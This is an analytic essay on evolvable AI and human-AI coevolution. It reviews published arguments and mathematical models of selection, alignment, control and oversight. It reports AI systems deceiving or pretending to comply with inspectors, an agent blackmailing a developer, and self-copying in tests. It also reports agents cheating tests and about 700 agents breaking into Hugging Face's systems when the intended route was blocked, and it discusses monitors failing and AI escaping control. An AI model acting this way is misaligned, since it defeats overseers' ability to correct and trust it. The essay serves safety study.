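Szathmáry thinks AI might also become a new evolving lineage. In April 2026, he and two co-authors, the virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller and the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels, published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They warn about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

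Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control copying. In AutoML-Zero, for example, researchers evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, and some central ideas of machine learning re-emerged. In an ecosystem scenario, humans control neither the criteria nor the copying, and whatever spreads best becomes common, as in Tierra. Müller and colleagues think that systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine are bringing AI closer to the ecosystem scenario, although people still set that system's tests.

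They also argue that evolvable AI could be dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. The rabies virus has only five genes, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria had no intentions, but they made much of the Earth uninhabitable for older forms of life when they first filled the air with oxygen. *Robot Evolution* had similarly argued that physical robots could do serious harm with the intelligence of an animal, or by cooperating in large numbers as ants do.

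These examples show that a replicator does not need intelligence to do great harm. They are weaker evidence that AI will do so soon, because natural selection had a very long time to adapt viruses and bacteria. Müller and colleagues answer that AI could evolve much faster, because it could pass on what it had learned. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports their suggestion that a language model could work out what it needed to survive and then find suitable code in public libraries. Bacteria also borrow genes from other species, but they can't plan which ones to look for.

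*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds the ecological argument that AI and humans share resources, so an efficient self-copying system will "sooner or later" divert something people need to survive. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, argues more hopefully that living things and AI are suited to very different environments, so the two might do each other little harm if both behave intelligently. But a population under blind selection does not plan where to live. The ecological argument is sound if the copies multiply until electricity or land runs short, though a lack of chips might stop them earlier. Programs that cannot make chips still need the people who do, but blind selection would not make them spare those people.

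Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which AI will "replace or at least dominate humans". Replacement alone would not be a transition in the narrower sense, just as grey squirrels displacing red ones in Britain was not. Müller and colleagues therefore point to changes within AI, such as teams of agents that work as units and new ways of passing on model changes. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks replies in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) that similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they do not yet show that a transition is under way. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that two steps are missing, since people still maintain the machines and limits on how people deploy AI still restrict open-ended evolution.

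### Whether breeding for ability weakens control

Boudry set out his objections at length in May 2026 and condensed them into a letter to PNAS, which appeared with a reply in July. Much of the disagreement is about the comparison with domestic animals that he and Friederich drew in their paper.

Müller and colleagues argue that domestication is a misleading comparison because farmers selected traits such as milk yield, which do not help a cow escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive them or get round their controls. In breeding, a change in one trait that comes from selecting another is called a correlated response, and the Price equation gives its size. Let *x* be a model's ability and *y* how easily people can control it. Suppose developers copy the models with the highest *x* + *λy*, where *λ* is the weight they give to control. The selection term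 for control is

*k* [Cov(*x*, *y*) + *λ* Var(*y*)]

where *k* measures how strongly they select. If ability and control are unrelated, the covariance is zero and any positive weight on control improves it. If abler models are harder to control, the covariance is negative. With a correlation of −0.3, and both traits on scales with a variance of 1, selection reduces control unless *λ* is above 0.3. Developers would then have to give control at least three-tenths as much weight as ability, or make up the loss through retraining.

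Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and that the programs now far outplay any human but are no harder to control. This refutes the claim that greater ability always weakens control. But a chess program only chooses chess moves, so its strength at chess was never much related to its ability to evade control. Agents that write software and use the internet are different, because the skills that make them useful would also help them evade control.

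*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers in a single sentence that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability increases the risk. It does not estimate how strong the trade-off is, so neither Boudry's example nor the reply settles the question. Researchers could investigate it by comparing how reliably people can correct or stop models of different ability.

### Whether many breeders are still breeders

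Müller and colleagues say that Boudry and Friederich mostly assumed companies control copying. But when a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them cheaply. To Müller and colleagues, this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because even if the company bred its model to be docile, a social media platform might select versions that hold people's attention, and criminals might select versions that evade filters.

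Boudry answers that domestication has usually had many breeders. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a central plan, and people bred dogs in many directions. He thinks varied aims make AI systems less likely to converge on one selfish type. He is right that many people making different choices is not blind selection, and the published reply does not address this point.

However, more breeders also means more chances for someone to lose control. If each of 1,000 independent breeders has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of letting a self-copying system escape, the chance of at least one escape in a year is about 63 per cent. One escape can be enough, as happened in 1957 when 26 swarms of African honeybees escaped from a project in Brazil to breed better bees for the tropics. Their descendants, which interbred with European honeybees and defend their nests much more aggressively,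 had reached Texas by 1990.

### Rare failures and deception

In their reply, Müller and colleagues object that people will have to judge complex AI systems by outward behaviour, and so could miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails dangerously in one conversation in a million. A developer who tests it in 10,000 conversations has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If the model then has a billion conversations a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day.

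Boudry agrees that testing only a model's outward behavior carries some risk, but repeats that dog breeders managed without knowing any genetics. This comparison does not address rare catastrophes. A dog that turns vicious without warning injures a few people before its owner stops it, while a fault in a widely used model is present in every copy. Müller and colleagues have the better argument on this point, although developers can also study a model's inner workings, whereas early dog breeders could not study a dog's genes.

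Inspection can also select for the appearance people want. For centuries, Asian farmers weeding barnyard grass from their rice fields pulled up the plants that looked different from rice and missed those that resembled it, so the weed came to look like young rice. The farmers decided which plants survived, but they ended up with a weed that was harder to spot. This disguise took many generations to evolve, far more than AI models have had so far.

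Boudry adds that deception currently lowers a model's fitness because companies retrain models that deceive. He still sees no self-interest behind the deception. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. They cite an article in *IEEE Spectrum* about an AI agent that blackmailed a software developer. They are right that leverage does not require self-interest, because a threat can work regardless of what produced it.

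But they then suggest that leverage could help AI systems gain the ability to copy themselves with heritable variation. To start a lineage this way, a system would have to use its leverage to obtain copies of itself, and the copies would have to inherit the tendency to do the same. Their reply gives no example of both happening. It does report that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests. Müller and colleagues do not count this as evolution, but they think it could allow evolution to begin.

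### The antibiotic analogy

Suppressing a population that already evolves without human control is also difficult because imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help variants escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a harmful program has a billion copies, 1,000 of which can hide from the software that removes it, and each sweep deletes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies but only 10 per cent of the hidden ones.

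| Sweeps completed | Ordinary copies left | Hidden copies left | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 999,999 | 900 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 810 | 45% |
| 3 | 1 | 729 | 99.9% |

Three sweeps by the software remove nearly everything, but almost all the survivors can hide from it. If they multiply again, the same software will be nearly useless against them.

Imperfect control does not always fail in this way. Smallpox vaccination never reached everyone, yet the virus did not evolve resistance before people eradicated it. Vaccines usually act before a germ has multiplied much in the body, and they prepare the immune system to attack it in several ways at once, so resistant variants have fewer chances to arise and spread. Doctors likewise treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. If one copy in a million can evade each of two independent controls,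 only one in a trillion can evade both, and a population of a billion would probably contain none. The analogy therefore supports preventing uncontrolled copying more than it supports giving up on control.

Boudry expects a long arms race with feral AI, because computer viruses and parasites seldom win outright. He thinks feral AI could threaten human existence only if it improved too quickly for anyone to respond. The three scientists do not address this in their reply. But the chytrid fungus is an exception among parasites, and an arms race can kill many people without either side winning. Researchers estimated that drug-resistant bacterial infections directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

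### Controls on copying, and when to impose them

Müller and colleagues want human approval before an AI system is deployed or runs itself on new computers. They would treat model variants as genetic material, with records and reviews of adapters, which are small files that alter a model's behaviour, and merges, which combine the weights of several models. They also propose licences, staged releases, audits, and routine tests that put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. In its account, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says central human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". That standard cannot be met for models whose weights are already public, since nobody can recall every copy.

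To justify acting now, they cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment. The principle is that scientific uncertainty should not be a reason to delay cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. Boudry objects that caution can also cause harm. He argues that excessive fear of nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel, and that the resulting pollution killed tens of thousands of people.

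The Rio principle allows for costs because it covers only cost-effective measures. Müller and colleagues go further, saying that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. That rule could justify almost any restriction, since some expert can usually imagine a catastrophe. They also appeal to the "converging 'intuition'" they share with Hendrycks, which is weak evidence about timing, particularly in a reply whose title calls the threat too grave to leave to intuition.

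They had also asked in PNAS whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of wild selection, while AI has always been under human control. They replied that they had meant that people knew the possible routes to a new pandemic beforehand and could have regulated them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. He is right about the difference in evolutionary history, but regulators can restrict a known danger without knowing all the others. The two sides agree on the most relevant measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

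Such a ban needs a test for which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators ask of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check five properties:

- Copying: it can create new instances of itself without a person's help.
- Heredity: its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
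- Variation: it can rewrite or retrain itself, or combine with other models.
- Selection: rewards, popularity, sales or evasion affect which versions last.
- Access: it can use the internet, rented computers, robots or an institution's systems.

Checking for these five properties is more useful than giving a system a single score for intelligence. Tierra's programs had the first four properties but were harmless because they had no access to the outside world. A chatbot with a web browser has that access but normally cannot copy itself. Checking for the properties also means examining the software around a model. Rana and Singh cite an agent that can revise its own instructions, skills and memory during a continuous run, so it could change a great deal between official releases.

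Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record each system's ancestry, and would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Every variant would need a revocable digital signature, and developers would have to test whether it still shuts down in unfamiliar conditions. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but mostly propose prohibitions, and they don't say how much variation or how many generations they would allow. The prohibitions are easy to audit in a company that cooperates, but someone who runs a published model on private computers can remove the signature and keep no records.

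## November 2026: models of humans and AI evolving together

In 2023 Tyler Cowen complained that the Darwinian argument about AI had no formal model behind it. In November 2026 the financial economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied a detailed one. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* begins with Butler's suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because they depend on them, and works out when natural selection would make this true. The paper calls an AI copy "aligned", in a narrow sense, when it spends some of its resources on a service to people, whatever its goals.

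### Matching the odds

The model extends one that Lo published in 2011 with Thomas Brennan, now a law professor at Harvard. In the Brennan–Lo model, all members of a lineage face the same risk at the same time. Each takes one of two actions, and the share *f* that takes the first action is heritable. In the simplest case, the first action succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise the second succeeds. Members that took the successful action leave *m* copies each and the others leave none. The lineage therefore multiplies by *mf* or by *m*(1 − *f*), depending on which action succeeded. Because growth compounds, the average logarithm of these factors determines how fast the lineage grows in the long run:

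growth rate = *p* log(*mf*) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *f*))

The growth rate is highest where its derivative with respect to *f* is zero, which gives *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), so *f* = *p*. A lineage therefore grows fastest when its split between the two actions matches the odds.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that can either finish its task or obey a rule of conduct. Users reward finishing the task in 80 per cent of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20 per cent, applying the same standard to every copy of the agent in a generation. The table shows the result after ten generations, starting with 100 copies. Each rewarded copy leaves two copies in the next generation, and users reward finishing the task in eight of the ten generations.

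| Share of copies that finish the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100 |
| 80% | 68% | 687 |
| 90% | 74% | 441 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

A copy that always finishes the task has the best individual chance of survival, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time users reward following the rule instead. Some desert plants reduce a similar risk by keeping part of their seed dormant even in a wet year, so one drought does not end the line.

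The result depends on the copies sharing risk. If each copy faced a separate verdict, it would be best for all of them to finish the task. If they shared a verdict in half of all generations, it would be best for about 88 per cent of them to finish it.

### Why general benefit to humanity is not enough

In Lo and Zhao's larger model, a lineage is a family of AI copies with the same training recipe, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. The copies share weights, data centres and power supplies, so a single fault can stop them all. Such a shock has probability *p* in each generation. People then restore some of the copies, and the lineage may be able to restore others by itself.

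Helping people costs an aligned copy a fraction *c* of its resources in normal times. A self-directed copy spends everything on making more copies. Let *s* be the accuracy of people's targeting, meaning the chance that they restore an aligned copy. They restore a self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*. Human restoration is worth *h*ᴴ offspring to a copy that receives it, and the lineage's own restoration is worth *h*ᴬ to every copy. A copy then leaves this many offspring on average:

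| | After a shock | In normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned copy | *s* *h*ᴴ + *h*ᴬ | *m*(1 − *c*) |
| Self-directed copy | (1 − *s*) *h*ᴴ + *h*ᴬ | *m* |

Suppose aligned copies make humanity so prosperous that people can restore twice as many systems, which doubles *h*ᴴ for both kinds of copy. If people restore systems regardless of how they behaved, *s* is 1/2 and both kinds do equally well after a shock, but the aligned copy is still at a disadvantage in normal times. Selection then eliminates alignment, even though every AI lineage benefits from human prosperity. Butler's argument from dependence overlooked that a machine may depend on people completely and still gain no advantage over its rivals by helping them.

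Targeted restoration changes the result. In the extreme case, people target perfectly (*s* = 1) and the lineage cannot restore itself (*h*ᴬ = 0), so only aligned copies survive a shock. If a share *f* of the copies is aligned, the growth rate is

*p* log(*f* *h*ᴴ) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *cf*))

Setting the derivative to zero gives *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*), which simplifies to *f* = *p*/*c*. If a shock strikes one generation in fifty and helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources, the best share of aligned copies is 0.02/0.10, or 20 per cent, and these copies protect the lineage against shocks.

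When targeting is imperfect but better than chance, the best share is

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*h*ᴬ/*h*ᴴ)/(2*s* − 1)

with 0 in place of any negative result and 1 in place of any result above 1. The second term reflects restoration that goes to self-directed copies by mistake. The third reflects the lineage's ability to recover without people, which makes insurance from them less valuable.

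### The two thresholds

Some alignment survives only if *f*\* is above zero. This requires people's accuracy to be greater than

*s*ₘᵢₙ = [(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *h*ᴬ/*h*ᴴ) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*]

or, equivalently, the lineage's own restoration capacity, as a fraction of the human one, to be less than

*h*ₘₐₓ = (2*s* − 1)*p* / [(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*)

With the same shock probability of 0.02 and cost of 0.10, accuracy must exceed 0.118/0.138, or about 86 per cent, for alignment to persist even if the lineage cannot restore itself. With perfect accuracy, alignment disappears once the lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches 0.02/0.098, or about 20 per cent of the human capacity. With 95 per cent accuracy, it disappears at about 13 per cent. AI could therefore rely on people for most of its recovery and still have no evolutionary reason to help them.

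These thresholds assume that people help AI only after a failure. They can also reward aligned copies in normal times. If the reward is a fraction *B* of a copy's normal yield, selection favours full alignment when

(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*

This resembles Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. At 95 per cent accuracy, a reward of about 11 per cent offsets a cost of 10 per cent. Regular rewards therefore look far more promising than rescue after rare disasters. But they work only if people reward conduct that really benefits them, not flattery like GPT-4o's.

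### How alignment can disappear

Lo and Zhao describe three ways in which selection can undo the conditions that favoured alignment. First, a lineage may invest in its own recovery. Each unit of resources invested this way gives it restoration capacity *ζ*, while a unit spent on helping people gives it (2*s* − 1)*h*ᴴ/*c*. With accuracy *s* of 95 per cent, a cost *c* of 0.10 and *h*ᴴ equal to 1, the return from helping people is 9. If shocks strike one generation in twenty, about 45 per cent of copies are aligned when *ζ* is below 9, and none are when it is above 9. The change is abrupt because the lineage still invests in protection, but above 9 it gets more protection per unit from its own recovery than from helping people.

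Growing numbers of AI copies can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of copies, targeting is perfect, and the lineage's own capacity starts at 2 per cent of the human one. With shocks and costs as in the threshold example, about 18 per cent of copies are aligned. If the AI population grows tenfold, each copy's share of human help falls to a tenth of what it was, the lineage's capacity rises to 20 per cent of the human one, and only 0.4 per cent of copies are aligned. The loss is permanent if self-directed copies can keep multiplying without people. But some kinds of restoration are not limited to a fixed number of copies, since a software patch can repair a million as easily as ten.

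Lastly, people may leave targeting to others, because checking which systems deserve help takes effort and everyone benefits from the alignment it produces. In the threshold example, if careful people judge with 95 per cent accuracy and everyone else restores systems at random, about 79 per cent of people must be careful before selection favours any alignment. Until that share is reached, careful people get nothing for their effort. Beyond it, targeting can spread only if they get enough of the benefit themselves.

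In the model, careful people become rarer because they have fewer descendants. That would take many generations, whereas real people could stop checking within a year. Free-riding is a real problem, but Lo and Zhao's model leaves out the usual solution, which is to pay for checking through taxes, as people do for food inspectors, so that nobody has to volunteer.

### When some alignment is too little

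Selection may favour some alignment but not enough to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao give human population growth as, in simplified notation,

*g* + *E* × [*f* *b* − (1 − *f*)*d*]

Here *g* is the rate at which humanity would grow without AI, *b* is the benefit from aligned activity and *d* the harm from self-directed activity. *E* is people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI copies become more numerous relative to people. If exposure has no upper limit, people survive in the long run only when the aligned share is above

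*d* / (*b* + *d*)

If aligned activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, the required share of aligned activity is one third. But with shocks in one of every fifty generations and a penalty of a tenth, selection after restoration alone favours an aligned share of at most a fifth. If AI can also outgrow humanity without human help, the human population falls towards zero while a fifth of AI activity benefits it.

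The outcome can depend on luck when a larger human population is better at restoring AI. A growing population provides more restoration, which favours more alignment, which helps the population grow further. Decline reinforces itself in the same way. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point, and alignment rose above the required share within ten human generations in 52 per cent of them. In one of these, five shocks struck during the first human generation. In a simulation where alignment did not reach the required share, there was a single shock, so AI multiplied faster and harmed people before alignment had risen enough.

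AI's complete dependence on humans does protect humanity in the model. If AI cannot restore itself, it can no longer recover from shocks once human numbers fall. Its numbers then collapse, and the human population recovers. That supports a modest version of Butler's claim. But in the equations a population can grow back however small it gets, whereas a few scattered survivors might not recover.

### Control, and what happens when it ends

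People can now exert a more direct influence than restoration by refusing to run or copy a system. Lo and Zhao represent this refusal as a penalty that removes a fraction of a copy's offspring. A lineage can comply, ignore the penalty, pretend to comply, or copy itself where people have no control. Lo and Zhao assume that pretending always works and that inspectors sometimes punish honest systems by mistake.

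In their example, compliance reduces offspring by 10 per cent, pretence by 15 per cent and escape by 20 per cent, and inspectors misjudge one copy in ten. Compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, systems do better by ignoring the rules. Above it, they do better by pretending, because honest systems lose more from each mistake. If inspectors misjudged only one copy in twenty, there would be no upper limit, and compliance would do best at any penalty above about 11 per cent. The example therefore supports accurate inspection more than mild punishment.

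Alignment that people achieve through control can fade once they lose that control. Suppose they then restore systems at random and give no rewards. If helping people reduces a system's reproduction by 5 per cent per AI generation, then over the 50 AI generations in a human one, a fully aligned lineage falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, of its former size relative to a self-directed rival. Alignment fades more slowly if people still choose which systems to restore. In three simulations of this kind, the average aligned share stayed at 87 per cent or more during the first human generation, although it would eventually fall to between 20 and 48 per cent. Getting close to those levels typically took 12 to 45 human generations, so people could mistake a slow decline for lasting success.

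People might also lose control because AI becomes too reliable. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao assume that people who can manage without AI have fewer offspring in normal times but survive when AI fails. If independence reduces offspring by 30 per cent and AI fails in 6 per cent of human generations, selection favours independence in 20 per cent of people. Halving the failure rate halves that share and reduces people's power to penalise AI. This decline is not inevitable, because hospitals and armies can require their staff to practise manual methods even if AI rarely fails.

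### How fast AI might evolve

The companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, uses the Brennan–Lo model to study speed. Lo and Zhao imagine that the odds suddenly change and a lineage's behaviour no longer matches them. If the first action now succeeds with probability *p*, the lineage loses growth in each generation equal to

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

They call this loss growth regret. If *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and *f* stays at 0.4, the regret is about 0.081, so the lineage ends each generation roughly 8 per cent smaller than it could have been.

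In their example, one individual in 10,000 already has the right behaviour, and they compare three ways for the population to adapt:

- **Darwinian evolution:** behaviour is fixed, so the population improves only as the rare, better-adapted lineage spreads. Cutting regret to 1 per cent of its original level takes about 145 generations.
- **Lamarckian evolution:** individuals also learn, closing a tenth of the gap in each generation, and pass the improvement on. This takes about 22 generations.
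- **Agent-directed evolution:** agents also generate variants of themselves, keep the best one and then learn. With one variant per generation, this takes about 6.2 generations, and with ten it takes 3.9.

Lamarckian evolution is not always faster than Darwinian evolution. In this example, Lo and Zhao can prove that it is only if learning closes more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation. At 1 per cent, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations, longer than Darwinian evolution. The advantage of agent-directed over Lamarckian evolution follows almost directly from the assumptions that agents learn just as well, that they also search, and that every variant moves in the right direction.

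The variants might instead move towards a wrong target. Suppose the best value of *f* is 0.6, but a faulty test rewards 0.7. Lo and Zhao prove that the agents approach 0.7, and that generating more variants gets them there sooner. The agents' test results keep improving while their true regret settles at about 0.023 per generation. Selection can still correct the population if a lineage with the right behaviour survives. But if that lineage starts as one in 10,000, it would need roughly 400 generations to equal the others in number. A developer who had deleted it would have no copy to restore. The "right" behaviour here is only the one that leaves the most copies, which people might not want.

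### Fixed types, simplified humans and missing designers

In the coevolution model, a lineage can keep a fifth of its copies aligned because each copy acts independently, but real copies of one model often respond to the same situation in the same way. Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case in which all copies in a lineage act alike in each generation. The lineage then cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With shocks in one generation in fifty and a penalty of a tenth for alignment, the accuracy people need rises from 86 to 99.4 per cent, even if AI cannot restore itself. Alignment through rescue is very fragile if copies behave alike, though adequate rewards in normal times would still favour alignment.

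The human side of the model is also highly simplified. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI harms people, so human decline under such AI is partly built into the equations. They also assume that benefits from AI raise population growth, but birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer. Their human population variable makes more sense as a rough measure of human welfare or power than as a forecast of how many people there will be.

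The model's most important omission is retraining. Each type keeps its behaviour, so only selection changes the average, and the transmission term of the Price equation is zero. Suppose helping people reduces a copy's reproduction by a fraction *c*, and developers retrain a fraction *u* of the self-directed copies in each generation to help people. If there are no shocks or rewards, the aligned share settles at *u*/*c*. When *c* is 5 per cent, retraining 4 per cent per generation keeps 80 per cent of all copies aligned, and retraining 5 per cent is enough to align them all. Developers could therefore offset the selection that Lo and Zhao describe with modest effort, if they kept control and the retraining worked.

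The designers may eventually be AIs. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, replaces random mutation with a branching tree of programs in which each program designs its successors. People decide only how much computing power each program gets. Fitness may not rise in this model, since a program might design a worse successor, which designs a worse one still. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of programs like itself.

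Harris finds that if deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, selection favours both deception and ability. He recommends allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, but agents can cheat automatic tests too, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Harris also shows that maximum fitness does not rule out disaster if the possible harm to people has no limit. In his model, AIs cannot communicate or adapt their designs to what people do.

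### Learning from rewards, and bargaining

In Brennan and colleagues' model, an agent's behaviour changes through experience. The agent counts how often people reward it for finishing a task and for obeying a rule, and gradually matches those frequencies, a process they call socialisation. But the agent learns whatever people reward, even if they should reward something else. If users reward breaking the rule in one case in a hundred, about one copy in a hundred will break it.

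Later training can undo what the agent has learned. Suppose it starts with one imaginary reward for each action and then sees people reward following the rule 98 times in a row. Its chance of breaking the rule falls to 1 per cent. Developers then put it in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. After 11 such rewards, its chance of breaking the rule is 12/111, or about 11 per cent, and after 98 it is 50 per cent. Longer socialisation therefore takes longer to reverse, but violations become much more common well before the agent's usual behaviour changes. An agent that forgets old experience is even easier to change.

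Brennan and colleagues connect this to a summer 2026 test in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks. The intended route was closed for 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, and about 700 agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is consistent with the effects of rewarding only finished tasks, but it does not show how the agents acquired the behaviour. Brennan and colleagues' experiments used small neural networks, so they do not show whether large language models count rewards in this way. The researchers also consider an outright ban on an action, which later rewards cannot weaken but which has serious drawbacks if the rule is wrong.

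*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) starts with a bargaining model in which humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people leaves them only what their cooperation is worth to it. If it could achieve 95 per cent as much without them, it would leave them at most 5 per cent. People who needed 10 per cent to live as well as they did before AI would be worse off, unless they could impose losses on the AI if bargaining broke down. In this model, the split depends on how well AI could manage without people, and greater ability alone does not change it.

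By this reasoning, comparative advantage protects people only if their contribution is worth at least as much to the AI as the resources they need. Mohseni concedes that people would lose nothing if AI could get all it wanted without taking what they have. He also assumes without proof that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable.

When AI variants compete, misaligned variants, which leave people nothing, have more resources for copying themselves. Mohseni shows that they spread unless the expected penalty for misalignment is at least as large as the share of resources that aligned variants leave people. If that share is 10 per cent, and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30 per cent of the resources of each one caught, the expected penalty is 15 per cent and aligned variants survive. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, they catch a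 smaller share of misaligned variants as those variants spread. In this example, misaligned variants take over once they make up more than a third of the population.

Other models are more abstract. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) finds that coexistence is stable under suitable governance, but that too little governance can lead to domination and too much can stifle development. This stability is less surprising because the equations include governance as a stabilising force. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats benchmark scores as the selection pressure on populations of models, but leaves competing evaluators with different standards to future work.

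### What researchers could measure

Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of plausible values in a version of their model without rewards or self-restoration. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4 per cent of them. When people also gave a reward equal to 20 per cent of a copy's normal yield, the figure rose to 36.4 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities of survival, because nobody has measured the values that the model needs. In particular, there is no record of shared failures from which to estimate their frequency.

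Several of these values are measurable. Cloud companies and AI developers could publish a shared record of failures that stop many copies at once. Researchers could estimate the cost of helpful conduct by comparing the earnings of otherwise similar systems. They could also give many copies the same dilemma to see how often the copies act alike. To measure targeting, auditors could check how often an institution misjudges systems and how often it supports those it judges good. An institution that supports 90 per cent of the systems it judges good and 10 per cent of those it judges bad, and misjudges one system in ten, has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, which is below the 86 per cent that the threshold example requires. Operators could measure AI's dependence on people by shutting down a service in a drill and recording how much of it recovers without staff.
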